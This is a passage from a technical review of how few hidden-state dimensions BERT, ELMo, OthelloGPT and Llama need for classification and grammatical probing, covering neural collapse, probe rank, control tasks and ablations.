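On DBpedia, fine-tuning raises accuracy by only 0.31 points when the classifier can use the whole vector, but by 45 points when it can use only five coordinates. So most of the information was present before fine-tuning, spread over many coordinates, and fine-tuning concentrated it. On IMDB, fine-tuning both concentrated information and added some, since accuracy with the whole vector also rose by almost six points.

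Five coordinates also do better on DBpedia than five principal components, although each component can combine all 768 coordinates. This is probably because Matton and de Oliveira used the task's labels to choose the coordinates, but chose the components only by their variance on other text. On IMDB, many coordinates would have worked almost equally well, since about 7% of them, or roughly fifty, exceed 93% accuracy on their own.

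### Two or three coordinates with the original head

In *Few Dimensions are Enough*, Fukuhata and Kano (2025) ran a more demanding version on eight GLUE tasks. They kept the fine-tuned head, without training a new classifier, and set all but two or three coordinates of the [CLS] vector to zero. Seven of the tasks are classification tasks, and the eighth, STS-B, is to predict a numerical score for how similar two sentences are. Scores in the table are test accuracy in percent, except for CoLA and STS-B, which use correlations multiplied by 100. The third column shows how much the full model's score varies with the random seed used for fine-tuning.

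| Task | All 768 | All 768, four other seeds | Best pair | Best triple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (does one sentence imply or contradict another, or neither?) | 83.2 | 83.1–83.3 | 75.1 | 78.8 |
| QQP (are two questions duplicates?) | 90.1 | 90.0 | 89.0 | 88.7 |
| QNLI (does a sentence answer a question?) | 88.7 | 88.7–89.0 | 87.9 | 88.3 |
| RTE (does one sentence imply another?) | 67.5 | 64.6–67.2 | 65.3 | 69.0 |
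| MRPC (are two sentences paraphrases?) | 77.9 | 78.2–80.4 | 76.5 | 76.7 |
| SST-2 (is a film review positive?) | 94.8 | 94.3–95.0 | 94.2 | 94.7 |
| CoLA (is a sentence grammatical?) | 53.1 | 50.3–54.5 | 54.3 | 58.5 |
| STS-B (how similar are two sentences?) | 88.8 | 88.2–88.7 | 86.1 | 86.5 |

Fukuhata and Kano conclude that two or three dimensions are generally enough for the simpler tasks, with MNLI as the exception. That is a fair summary of the table, although the losses on QQP and STS-B are also larger than the variation between seeds.

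However, these are the best sets from a large search. There are 294,528 possible pairs of coordinates and about 75 million triples. Fukuhata and Kano drew 2,945 random pairs for the three largest tasks (MNLI, QQP and QNLI) and 14,726 for the others. For triples, the largest samples were 752 and 75,202, respectively. They ranked the sets by their score on validation data, then tested the best ones on separate data.

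The separate test data matter because the best of many noisy scores is usually inflated by chance. On CoLA, the winning pair scored 60.3 in validation, above the full model's 55.8, but only 54.3 on the test. The test scores are noisy too. The five best triples for RTE scored between 67.9 and 68.6 in validation, but between 61.4 and 69.0 on the test. With only about 277 test examples, RTE's scores have a standard error of almost 3 points, so the 69.0 in the table is no evidence that three coordinates work better than all 768.

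A test set can't correct for the size of the search, though. On MNLI, the best of 75 triples scored 71.2 and the best of 752 scored 78.8. On CoLA, going from 75 triples to 75,202 raised the best score from 49.5 to 58.5. These results show that good sets exist and that a search can find them, but they are weak evidence of how a typical pair or triple performs. A larger search might narrow the gap on MNLI.

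On the easiest tasks, good sets are common enough that the search hardly matters. Among 75 random triples on SST-2, the best scored 94.3 and the fifth best 92.9, so roughly one triple in fifteen loses less than two points. On MNLI, however, the fifth best of 75 scored 66.8, more than 16 points below the full model.

The search also has to make up for keeping the old head. Suppose that head adds two coordinates and classifies a review as positive if the sum exceeds 12. Positive reviews have the vector (8, 6) and negative ones (6, 4), so the sums are 14 and 10 and the head is always right. If we set the second coordinate to zero, the sums become 8 and 6, and the head classifies every review as negative. A new classifier with a threshold of 7 could still separate the reviews perfectly using the remaining coordinate.

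Something like this seems to happen in BERT. Fukuhata and Kano looked for coordinates whose removal did the most damage to good triples, and combined the top five into pairs. One pair for MRPC scored 28.4%, about what a model would score if it answered "not a paraphrase" almost every time, since MRPC has about two paraphrases for every non-paraphrase. The best such pair for QQP reached only 77.9%, while the best random pair reached 89.0%. A search over thousands of sets can therefore succeed partly by finding coordinates whose sum happens to suit the old threshold. Retraining the head on each set would show how much information the coordinates contain.

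Classifiers with similar scores can also make different mistakes. On CoLA, the five best pairs all rejected some grammatical sentences that the full model accepted. Several of these sentences had an unusual word order or left words out, as in "robin will eat cabbage but she won't ice cream".

### Why K − 1 directions are always enough

A linear head for K classes gives class k the score

zₖ = wₖ · c + bₖ,

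where c is the [CLS] vector, wₖ is the k-th row of the head's weight matrix and bₖ is a constant. Softmax depends only on score differences, such as each class's lead over the last class:

zₖ − z_K = (wₖ − w_K) · c + (bₖ − b_K), for k = 1, …, K − 1.

This involves only K − 1 vectors, aₖ = wₖ − w_K. Let P be the perpendicular projection onto the space they span, which has at most K − 1 dimensions. Each aₖ already lies in that space, so Paₖ = aₖ, and

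aₖ · (Pc) = (Paₖ) · c = aₖ · c.

Every score difference stays the same, so every predicted probability does too. For DBpedia, an experimenter can discard 755 of the 768 dimensions without changing any predicted probability. A two-class task needs only the direction w₁ − w₂. STS-B also needs only one direction, because its head computes a single number.

Two dimensions can therefore be enough for sentiment classification. The bound may also explain why MNLI is the exception in the GLUE results. It is the only one of the eight tasks with three classes, and reproducing its head takes up to two directions, while the others need one. The smaller search doesn't explain the gap, because QQP and QNLI had equally small searches and lost about a point. MNLI may also be harder, and we can't tell from these eight tasks which explanation is right.

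The argument applies only to the vector that goes directly into the linear head. Many BERT implementations put another nonlinear layer between the final [CLS] vector and the head, so the bound applies to that layer's output. No such bound exists earlier in the network. Suppose a later layer computes whether two numbers have the same sign. The answer is yes or no, so K − 1 = 1, but no single direction in the plane of the two numbers is enough to determine it. Computing whether an even number of m inputs are negative would require all m directions.

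Reproducing a given head exactly takes at most K − 1 dimensions, and a new head can sometimes classify correctly with fewer. For example, suppose fourteen classes lie at fourteen points around a circle in a plane. If each class uses its own point as its weight vector, the correct class scores highest at every point, so two dimensions are enough. It is therefore possible for Matton and de Oliveira to have got 99.0% on DBpedia from five coordinates, even though K − 1 is 13.

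The bound can't explain the effect of fine-tuning, because it applies equally before and after. The linear classifier on untuned BERT, which scored 99.02% on DBpedia, also depends on at most 13 directions. These were hard to find without knowing the classifier, and five individual coordinates gave only 53.67%. After fine-tuning, one can find good directions just by looking for high variance in Wikipedia sentences, or by picking a few raw coordinates, and this still needs explaining. Whether the number of labels also matters in an untuned model, which has no head trained for those labels, is a separate question.

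### Neural collapse

A likely explanation comes from research on image classifiers. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, trained three types of network on seven image datasets, and continued long after the networks had almost stopped making errors on the training images. They measured the last layer's activations and found a pattern that they named neural collapse:

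1. The activations within each class converge to the class mean.
2. The class means, measured from the overall mean, approach equal lengths and the widest possible equal angles.
3. The rows of the head line up with the class means.
4. The network's decision becomes equivalent to choosing the nearest class mean.

The class means form an equilateral triangle when there are three classes and a regular tetrahedron when there are four. With K classes, the cosine between any two means is −1/(K − 1).

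Collapse would put the useful directions first in a PCA. The total covariance of the activations is the sum of two parts,

Σ_T = Σ_B + Σ_W,

where Σ_B describes the spread of the class means and Σ_W the spread within classes. Measured from their overall average, the K means of equally large classes add up to zero, so the last one follows from the others and together they span at most K − 1 dimensions. As Σ_W approaches zero, all the variance ends up in those dimensions. For this purpose only the first property matters, because K points span at most K − 1 dimensions around their average however they are arranged.

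The training signal also favours these directions. If pₖ is the predicted probability of class k, and yₖ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, the gradient of the usual cross-entropy loss with respect to c is

Σₖ (pₖ − yₖ) wₖ = Σₖ (pₖ − yₖ)(wₖ − w_K).

The two sides are equal because the differences pₖ − yₖ add up to zero. So at every training step, the loss pulls each [CLS] vector along the same K − 1 directions that determine the prediction. The vector may not move exactly along them, because training changes it only through weights that all texts share. But over many steps, the variance along these directions should grow.

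Matton and de Oliveira compared the share of variance that each principal component explained before and after fine-tuning. On IMDB only the first component gained, and on DBpedia the first 13 gained or held steady. Both counts equal K − 1, where K is the number of classes. On AG News the first four gained, one more than K − 1, and the fifth fell to 0.76 of its earlier share. They proposed that the [CLS] vector develops a "natural dimensionality" close to the number of classes, but said that they had not tested this substantively.

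Reduced spread within classes would also explain why raw coordinates work. Suppose the means of two classes differ by Δⱼ along coordinate j, and the texts of each class scatter around their mean with standard deviation σⱼ. How well this coordinate separates the classes depends on the ratio Δⱼ/σⱼ. The two means usually differ at least slightly along nearly every coordinate, so if the scatter shrinks along all of them, many coordinates become good classifiers at once.

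The collapse in these BERT models must be partial, though. If it were complete, each coordinate would have one fixed value per class, and a linear classifier could tell all 14 DBpedia classes apart from a single coordinate, as long as its 14 values differed. If the coordinate's value is x and its value for class k is mₖ, the classifier could give class k the score mₖx − mₖ²/2, which is highest for the mₖ closest to x. The best single coordinate reached only 60.9%. One would also expect partial collapse from the training schedule, since Matton and de Oliveira's models converged in under four passes through the data, whereas Papyan and colleagues trained for 300 or 350.

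The choice of optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates, may also matter. Zhao, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizer Choice Matters for the Emergence of Neural Collapse*, trained image classifiers in about 3,900 runs and found that full collapse did not emerge with AdamW, the optimiser that Matton and de Oliveira used. AdamW shrinks the weights directly at each step, while the older Adam adds the shrinkage to the gradient. In one comparison, the measure of spread within classes still fell by 97.2% with AdamW, against 99.5% with Adam. The measure of how irregularly the class means were arranged fell by only 32.4% with AdamW, against 63.9% with Adam. Low rank depends on the spread within classes, so AdamW should still produce it.

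Direct measurements on fine-tuned BERT are less clear. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte et al., 2025) tracked the ratio of within-class to between-class spread on MultiNLI (the source of the MNLI task) and on a dataset of toxic comments. The ratio fell during the first few epochs and then levelled off, without approaching zero even after more than three times the usual number of training steps. But the vectors measured for MultiNLI had 98,304 entries (128 × 768), so they appear to combine the hidden states of all 128 tokens. The other tokens still have to represent different words, and their spread could hide a collapse in [CLS]. Repeating the measurement on only the 768 numbers that the head uses would take little compute and would largely settle the question.

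*When Annotators Disagree, Topology Explains* (2025) also found that fine-tuning did not collapse each class into one simple cluster. The study grouped nearby text embeddings into regions before and after fine-tuning on a two-class task. Fine-tuning made the labels within each region more uniform, and afterwards the model gave a single prediction throughout more than 98% of the regions, even for texts on which human annotators disagreed.

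Even complete collapse would only partly explain the accuracy figures, because collapse is measured on training examples and accuracy on new ones. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) shows that an image classifier's activations did not collapse on test images. In some of its experiments, more collapse on the training set was accompanied by worse test performance. A few dimensions can still be enough to classify test data, as long as the scatter within each class is small compared with the distance between classes.

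The explanation also requires few classes. *Linguistic Collapse* (2024) lists this among the usual conditions for collapse, along with balanced classes, clean labels and training beyond zero error. A language model that chooses among tens of thousands of tokens usually has far more classes than dimensions, so the K − 1 bound doesn't limit the rank of its representations.

### Earlier layers

Harley and colleagues examined an image classifier with ten classes and eight blocks. Nine directions are enough at its head. In the early blocks, the support vector machine needs far more components to reach 90% of its best accuracy, but the number falls from block to block, to two or three in the last three blocks.

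In the second half of the network, those two or three components carried only 20% to 40% of the variance, but that was enough for 90% of the best accuracy. Neural collapse predicts roughly this share. With ten evenly arranged classes and no scatter within them, nine components would each carry a ninth of the variance, or 11%, so two would carry 22% and three 33%. The common practice of keeping enough components for 90% of the variance would therefore greatly overestimate how many this classifier needs.

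Harley and colleagues suggest that the network collapses fully between the fourth and fifth blocks, because all three of their classifiers behave alike from there on. This evidence is indirect, because classes can be easy to separate without having collapsed to points. Measuring the spread within each class at each block would test the claim more directly.

In BERT, Fukuhata and Kano took two coordinates of the [CLS] vector from an earlier layer and fed them straight into the final head. This can work because skip connections carry each layer's vector forward, so a coordinate tends to keep its meaning from one layer to the next. On five tasks, including SST-2 and CoLA, layer 11 did about as well as layer 12. It did significantly worse on MNLI, QNLI and RTE, which all require comparing two texts. SST-2 scores dropped sharply below layer 10, while STS-B scores dropped sharply only from layer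 5 to layer 4. These drops may reflect the reused head or the particular coordinates tried, rather than missing information.

### Removing half of a text embedding

Dropping coordinates at random can also do surprisingly little harm in models that have no fixed set of classes. In *Randomly Removing 50% of Dimensions in Text Embeddings has Minimal Impact*, Takeshita, Takeshita and colleagues (2025) studied six text encoders, which turn a text into one vector, or embedding, and learn to place related texts close together. When they removed a random half of the coordinates, the encoders kept between 95.4% and 98.2% of their original performance on 12 classification datasets. Retrieval, where the encoder has to find the right document for a query, was more sensitive, with encoders keeping between 87.3% and 99.6% across 14 datasets.

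This is a much weaker kind of redundancy than in fine-tuned BERT. Half of an embedding is still 192 numbers for the smallest of these encoders and 2,048 for the largest, whereas Matton and de Oliveira kept five. It also doesn't imply low rank, because embeddings that use all their dimensions equally would still work with a random half of them removed. The similarity of two texts with embeddings x and y is typically the sum of the products xⱼyⱼ over all d coordinates. Doubling the sum of a random half of the products gives an estimate of the full sum with a standard error of about s√d, where s is the standard deviation of the products. If s is about as large as their average, the error for d = 768 is 3.6% of the full sum.

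This would fit some negative results from Takeshita and colleagues, who trained encoders further and saved copies along the way. The embeddings became more evenly spread and their coordinates less correlated, but the share of performance they kept when halved hardly changed. Removing the few coordinates with unusually large values also made little difference in five of the six encoders.

Their explanation is that many coordinates are harmful, so a random cut removes some harmful ones along with the useful ones. They removed one coordinate at a time and found that 430 of the 1,024 coordinates in one encoder, E5-large, lowered its average classification score. But almost all the scores lie between 0.7140 and 0.7146, so chance could determine whether many of these coordinates count as harmful or useful. Removing many supposedly harmful coordinates together raised the retrieval scores of some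 encoders, which is better evidence.

When PCA halved the embeddings, every encoder kept at least 98.5% of its classification performance. But on retrieval, the encoder Contriever kept only 77.3% with PCA, compared with 87.3% with random removal. Retrieval can depend on small differences between documents, and PCA discards the directions with the least variance first.

Takeshita and colleagues also removed half the dimensions of the last hidden state in two text generators, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Llama's accuracy fell from 76.4% to about 1% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but only from 68.1% to about 58% on the multiple-choice test MMLU. On SQuAD 2.0, a reading test, both models scored 50.07% whichever half remained, close to their scores with the full hidden state. A model that never answered anything would also score 50.07%, because that is the share of SQuAD 2.0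 questions that have no answer in the text.

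## The smallest subspace from which a probe recovers grammar

BERT's pretraining includes no part-of-speech labels, yet probes can recover parts of speech from its hidden states with high accuracy. Hernandez and Andreas found that ten or fewer dimensions are enough for this, which is good evidence that part-of-speech information occupies a low-dimensional subspace of the hidden states. But the exact number depends heavily on the probe, and a successful probe doesn't show that BERT itself uses those dimensions.

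### Training a projection and a probe together

The experiment covered BERT-base and ELMo, an older language model with two recurrent layers and 1,024 numbers per word. In both models, layer 0 holds word vectors that don't yet take account of context. Hernandez and Andreas kept the models frozen and trained probes on the Penn Treebank, a collection of English sentences with grammatical annotation. There were three tasks:

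- Part of speech: give a word one of 45 tags, such as "plural noun".
- Dependency label: given two words with a direct link in the sentence's grammatical tree, name their relation, again from 45 options.
- Dependency edge: find the word that a given word depends on. In "the author sleeps", "author" depends on "sleeps".

For each task, Hernandez and Andreas looked for the smallest number of dimensions, d, from which a probe comes within five percentage points of the best accuracy on the full hidden states. Gradient descent can't minimise d directly, because rank changes in whole steps, so they trained a new projection Π and probe for each d they tried. Every probe is a two-layer network,

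softmax(W₂ ReLU(W₁x)),

where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. The input x is the projected hidden state of one word, or of two words in the dependency tasks. The table shows the results for BERT: the accuracy in percent, followed by the smallest sufficient d.

| Task | Layer 0 | Layer 1 | Layer 4 | Layer 8 | Layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 81 / 4 | 84 / 5 | 88 / 6 | 88 / 7 | 85 / 10 |
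| Part of speech, control | 77 / 26 | 80 / 128 | 80 / 128 | 75 / 256 | 68 / 256 |
| Dependency label | 83 / 6 | 88 / 6 | 90 / 5 | 90 / 5 | 88 / 6 |
| Dependency label, control | 47 / 256 | 43 / 256 | 38 / 256 | 25 / 64 | 20 / 24 |
| Dependency edge | 60 / 13 | 71 / 17 | 77 / 13 | 81 / 13 | 76 / 20 |
| Dependency edge, control | 80 / 7 | 80 / 9 | 79 / 10 | 71 / 12 | 65 / 11 |

At layer 12, a probe recovers parts of speech with 85% accuracy from ten of the 768 dimensions. With ELMo, a probe needs five or six dimensions for this task and three to five for dependency labels. Context makes parts of speech easier to recover but doesn't reduce the number of dimensions needed. A probe on layer 8 of BERT scores seven points higher than one on layer 0, but it needs seven dimensions instead of four.

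### What the control tasks rule out

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed control tasks to check whether a probe reads grammar from the hidden states or memorises each word's label. For parts of speech, they gave every distinct word a random tag and used it wherever that word appeared. "Dog" might be tagged as an adverb in every sentence and "cat" as a preposition. Because similar words get unrelated labels, a probe has to learn each word separately, and it can only guess the labels of words it never saw in training. For dependency labels, Hernandez and Andreas assigned one of the 45 labels at random to each pair of words.

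At layer 12, the probe needs 256 dimensions to reach even 68% on the control task of random tags, so it cannot learn just any labelling of words from ten dimensions. If it could, its success with real tags would not be evidence about grammar. The control also rules out the possibility that hidden states are so similar to one another that everything in them is low-dimensional.

However, the control doesn't show that grammar is special. Random labels ignore every kind of similarity between words, so labels for topic or sentiment might also need only a few dimensions. A probe can also get most parts of speech right from the word alone. In *Pareto Probing*, Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) looked up each word's label in the training data and got 86% right in English, with a coarser set of tags.

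A small d is meaningful only if accuracy is high, because the criterion compares each probe with the best one for the same task. In BERT's upper layers, accuracy on the dependency-label control falls from 47% to 20%, which leaves less performance to preserve. The control therefore seems to become more compact, with d falling from 256 to 24. In a BERT with random weights, one dimension is enough for this control, at an accuracy of about 11%.

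The dependency-edge control is an exception. It needs fewer dimensions than the real task at every layer of BERT, and in the lower layers it is also more accurate. The control randomly assigns each distinct word one of three rules: attach to itself, to the first word of the sentence, or to the last. Hernandez and Andreas suspect that this is too easy because a nonlinear probe can easily memorise three outcomes, and they point out that linear probes do worse on it. But switching to linear probes of the same rank lowers accuracy on the control by at most five points, and it lowers accuracy on the real task by more than that on the control at four of the five BERT layers.

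The small number of rules may matter more than the nonlinearity. Storing one of three equally likely rules takes about 1.6 bits per word, while storing one of 45 equally likely tags would take 5.5. To apply the rules, a probe also needs the words' positions, which are easy to recover. *Introducing Orthogonal Constraint in Structural Probes* (Limisiewicz and Mareček, 2020) predicted a word's position from 20 dimensions of the larger BERT model, with a correlation of 0.98. The control is therefore a weak comparison for dependency edges, and the 13 to 20 dimensions that the real task needs are hard to interpret without a better control.

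Control accuracy depends on the hidden states as well as the probe. In ELMo, accuracy on random part-of-speech tags falls from 95% at layer 0 to 82% at layer 2, presumably because the word's identity becomes harder to recover. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that success on a control task can come only from the probe. Its method, which recovers labels by prompting the model, scored 74% on random tags, so it looked unselective by this measure, although another test had shown the opposite.

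### Rank as a measure of probe complexity

Hewitt and Liang limited rank for a different reason: to make probes simpler, so that they would memorise less. They defined selectivity as

accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task,

and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, still presents it as a check on probes. The table shows their results for parts of speech, in percent, on ELMo's first contextual layer.

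| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, full rank | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| Network with one hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |

Limiting the linear probe to rank 10 barely lowers its accuracy on real tags but lowers it by about seven points on random ones. The hidden layer raises accuracy by only 0.1 points on real tags but by more than 20 on random ones, so most of its extra capacity goes into memorisation. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, did not reliably make such probes more selective.

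Limiting a linear probe's rank is the same as limiting the dimension of the subspace it can use. A weight matrix A of rank r factors into LR, where R has r rows, so the probe computes L(Rh) and depends on the hidden state h only through r directions. R then serves the same purpose as Π. Ebrahimi and colleagues used the same kind of limit to compare grammar in ordinary and adversarially fine-tuned models.

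This equivalence lets us check how much the choice of probe affects the number of dimensions. With the two-layer probe, Hernandez and Andreas found that ELMo's first contextual layer needs 5 dimensions for real tags and 256 for random ones. Five dimensions are also enough for a linear probe on real tags, where it scores 94%, compared with 97% at full rank. For random tags, a linear probe needs between 11 and 44 dimensions, because Hewitt and Liang's linear probe at rank 10 just misses the five-point tolerance, and no linear probe for 45 tags needs more than 44 directions, by the K − 1 argument for classification heads. Real tags need fewer dimensions than random ones with either probe, but much of the gap between 5 and 256 comes from the choice of the two-layer probe.

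One reason is that the two-layer probe can do much better on random tags when it has many dimensions, which raises the accuracy that a smaller probe has to reach. Another is that Hernandez and Andreas gave the hidden layer as many units as the probe has inputs. With 10 inputs and 45 tags, the probe has 10² + 45 × 10 = 550 weights, not counting the projection. With 256 inputs it has 77,056. A larger d therefore gives the probe more room to memorise as well as more information about the word. Fixing the size of the hidden layer would separate the two effects.

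An expressive probe can also make d smaller. Suppose words of class A have the value −1 or 1 along some direction and words of class B have the value 0. A two-layer probe can separate the classes using this direction alone, but a linear probe cannot, because B lies between the two groups of A.

The five-point criterion puts no limit on the probe, so taken literally it gives d = 1 for almost any task. A model produces only finitely many hidden states for texts of limited length, and projecting them onto almost any single direction gives each one a different number. A sufficiently complicated probe could then map each number to its label. The measured values of d are larger because real probes have limited size and learn from limited data.

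Hernandez and Andreas chose an expressive two-layer probe so that it could find information in any form. For parts of speech in BERT, linear probes of the same rank scored within one point of the two-layer probes at every layer. On random tags at layer 12, the linear probe scored 54% and the two-layer probe 68%. The small dimensions for real parts of speech are therefore fairly robust to the choice of probe, but those for the controls are not.

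Results for sentence structure are more sensitive to the training method. Limisiewicz and Mareček predicted a word's depth in the grammatical tree, which is its number of links from the root. Their probe rotates the 1,024-dimensional hidden state, multiplies each coordinate by a learned weight, and uses the squared length of the result as its prediction. After training, 137 weights were not close to zero, and the predictions had a rank correlation of 0.858 with the true depths. A small penalty on the weights reduced this to 26 dimensions and a correlation of 0.856. A larger penalty left one dimension and a correlation of 0.822, still within a tolerance of 0.05. So 137 was far from the minimum, and we should expect other estimates to fall when someone searches harder for a small subspace.

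### Accuracy against complexity

Pimentel and colleagues recommend plotting a probe's accuracy against its complexity instead of reporting a single number. They measure complexity by the rank of the probe's weight matrix or by the matrix's nuclear norm, the sum of its singular values, and credit an earlier study by Hewitt and Manning with a similar experiment on rank. For each representation, they train many probes and keep those that no other probe beats on both accuracy and complexity. These probes form a curve called the Pareto frontier. The smallest d that gives an accuracy within five points of the best is one point on such a curve. Judged only by that d, BERT's layer 0 looks better than layer 8 for parts of speech, although probes on layer 8 reach higher accuracy.

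Their results also show a problem with aiming only for simplicity. Among the simplest probes, one-hot encoding was the best representation, even though it only gives each word its own coordinate and contains no grammatical information. Rank is misleading here because it ignores the width of the input. A 45-by-768 matrix of rank 10 has 10 × (45 + 768 − 10) = 8,030 free parameters. For one-hot vectors with a vocabulary of 20,000 words, a matrix of the same rank has 200,350, or roughly ten per word. Ranks are therefore comparable between layers of one model, but not between representations of very different widths.

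Description length avoids having to choose a rank. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, calculated how many bits it would take to send the labels to someone who already has the hidden states. One version of this total is

bits to describe the probe + Σᵢ −log₂ p(yᵢ | xᵢ),

where p(yᵢ | xᵢ) is the probability that the probe gives to the correct label of word i. A complicated probe only pays for itself if it improves the predictions enough. On ELMo's first contextual layer, accuracy was 97.5% for real tags and 91.9% for random ones, but the description lengths were 85 and 470 kilobits. This is a much clearer difference than the one in accuracy, and it didn't require any tuning of the probe's size. Description length doesn't identify a subspace, though, so it complements a rank sweep rather than replacing it.

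### Nested subspaces and single neurons

Hernandez and Andreas also looked for smaller subspaces inside the one for parts of speech. They kept the four noun tags, merged all the others into one, and searched for the smallest subspace from which a probe reached 95% accuracy. Inside that smaller subspace, they searched for one for proper nouns. They did the same for verbs and then present-tense verbs. In many layers, the noun and verb subspaces had about half as many dimensions as the one for all tags. BERT's layers 0, 1 and 4 had no smaller subspace for nouns.

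Some of this nesting is expected from the set-up. Distinguishing five labels is easier than distinguishing 45, and a linear probe never needs more than four directions to distinguish five. The fixed threshold is also easy to meet when the tags of interest are rare. If 5% of words were present-tense verbs, a probe that always predicted "other" would score 95%. Comparing the results with those for random groups of tags of the same size and frequency would show whether nouns and verbs have their own subspaces.

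These subspaces do not correspond to small sets of neurons (individual coordinates of the hidden state). Hernandez and Andreas trained a ten-dimensional projection and probe, then repeatedly set to zero the neuron whose removal did the least damage. For parts of speech, they could reduce BERT's hidden state from 768 to 512 neurons without a significant loss of accuracy. For dependency labels, accuracy started to fall immediately in some layers. They note that a better search might find smaller sets, so their result is only an upper bound on the number of neurons needed.

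The true number may be much lower. Torroba Hennigen, Williams and Cotterell (2020), in *Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection*, found that about 35 of the 768 neurons in the last layer of multilingual BERT were enough on average to recover a grammatical attribute such as tense or number, across 36 languages. Their probe describes the hidden states for each value of the attribute, such as past tense, by a mean and a covariance matrix. Keeping only the entries for a subset of neurons gives a probe suited to that subset, without further training. Hernandez and Andreas instead kept using a probe trained on all 768 neurons. Tense is also an easier task than choosing among 45 tags, so retraining their probe after each removal would be a useful test of whether fewer neurons are enough for their task.

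### Structured probes for a board game

Low rank is only one kind of simple structure. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2026) studies OthelloGPT, a small transformer that learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of moves. Each of the 64 squares is empty, holds the current player's piece, or holds the opponent's piece. Linear probes can recover a square's state from the 512-dimensional hidden state with 99% accuracy, using three directions per square, or 192 in total.

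A tensor-product probe shares information between squares. It first turns the hidden state h into a small matrix B with a learned linear map. It then gives square s and state c the score

rₛᵀ B f_c,

where rₛ is a learned vector for the square and f_c one for the state. The same three state vectors serve the whole board. With 52 numbers per square vector and 2 per state vector, this probe also reaches 99%, using 56,582 parameters instead of the 98,304 of the linear probes.

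To test whether the tensor-product probe captures only low-rank structure, Lee and colleagues stacked the linear probes into a 192-by-512 matrix and truncated it by SVD. At rank 80, which takes about as many parameters as the tensor-product probe, accuracy was only 85%. It reached 99% at rank 120, with about 50% more parameters. They conclude that the tensor-product probe captures structure beyond low rank.

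Part of the tensor-product probe's advantage may come from training. B has 52 × 2 = 104 entries, so the probe reads the hidden state through at most 104 directions, and it was trained under that limit. The linear probes were truncated only after training. *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* found, for another matrix, that truncating after training can do far more damage than training at low rank from the start. A linear probe trained at rank 104 would be a fairer comparison, though it would still need 73,216 parameters.

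Rank 120 is also hardly a reduction. Choosing among three states takes at most two directions per square, so 128 directions are always enough to reproduce the linear probes' decisions for all 64 squares. The state of an Othello board therefore seems to need most of the dimensions that a linear readout could use, even though its description has a simple structure that you can't see from the number of dimensions alone.

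### Information that a model uses

Changing OthelloGPT's hidden state along the directions found by either type of probe made the model predict the altered board's legal moves with almost no errors. The model therefore uses information along these directions, but Lee and colleagues don't claim that it represents the board in tensor-product form, because a probe's structure may differ from the model's.

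Information can be recoverable without being used at all. Hernandez and Andreas cite experiments by Ravichander and colleagues in which probes detected linguistic features even though the task's data did not require them. To find out whether BERT uses the subspaces for nouns and verbs, they removed them from the final layer. If the columns of V are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the subspace, the hidden state h becomes

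h − VVᵀh.

The subspace had four dimensions for nouns and three for verbs. BERT's own output layer then had to fill in a missing subject or verb in sentences such as "The author that the senators hurt is okay", where a distracting noun makes agreement harder.

Removing the noun subspace weakened BERT's preference for the correct form of the subject but hardly affected its choice of verb form, while removing the verb subspace weakened its preference for the correct verb form but hardly affected the subject. Each ablation is therefore a control for the other, and together they show that the damage depends on which dimensions are removed. BERT still put the right kind of word in each gap. The total probability of nouns in the subject position fell only from 0.85 to 0.82 without the noun subspace, and that of verbs in the verb position fell only from 0.54 to 0.50 without the verb subspace.

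This is good evidence that BERT's output layer depends on these directions. It is weaker evidence about how BERT works out agreement, because the ablation comes after the attention layers that connect "author" with "is" and affects only the output layer.

The ablation also does not show that the information is gone. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) removed the direction that a linear probe had found in small models trained on tasks such as tracking whether a string contains an odd number of ones. A new probe trained on the remaining dimensions was as accurate as the original, for example 98.8% after the removal and 98.7% before. This can happen when a layer represents the same value y twice, as (y, y). Removing the first coordinate disables a probe that reads it, but a new probe can read the second. Whether the model fails depends on which copy its later layers use, so the size of the drop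 in its performance does not show whether it needs the information.

There are signs of such copies in BERT. Hernandez and Andreas repeated their ablation with a method that trains linear probes and removes their directions until no linear probe beats guessing the most common label. The probability of verbs in the verb position then fell to 0.38, compared with 0.50 in the first ablation. Some of the extra damage may come from removing more dimensions, so a proper test of necessity also requires removing random subspaces of the same size.

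Another approach is to restrict the probe in advance. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* projects hidden states onto their top principal components before probing, to "restrict the probe to features the model uses". This assumes that the directions with the most variance are the ones the model uses, which the study's interventions only partly support. After probing Qwen3-1.7B for the probabilities of a random process's unobserved states, the researchers replaced the top eight components for one sequence with those for another. In most layers, this moved the model's prediction towards the one that suited the second sequence, so these components contain information the model uses.

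Hidden states also contain information that the model doesn't use. A probe could easily read from them which symbol usually follows the current one. But when the unobserved state changed slowly and the symbols were noisy, replacing this information had essentially no effect on the model's prediction. In the first three layers, the probe could also recover the probabilities of the unobserved states, but replacing the whole hidden state didn't change the prediction as expected. The same happened in every layer of another model, OLMo-2-1B.

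A direction with little variance can still matter to later layers, and a probe restricted to the top eight components would miss it. To test for such directions, one could replace the other 2,040 dimensions of Qwen's hidden state and check whether the model's prediction changes.

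## In-context classification in Llama 2 at ranks 1, 2 and 5

A large language model can classify texts without fine-tuning if its prompt contains a few solved examples. Yang, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Attention Heads and Task Vectors via Hidden State Geometry*, truncated the hidden states of Llama 2 as it did this. On two-label tasks, keeping only one or two directions often did not lower accuracy and sometimes raised it. These gains make it harder to treat the lowest rank that preserves accuracy as a measure of what the model needs.

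### Classifying from eight examples

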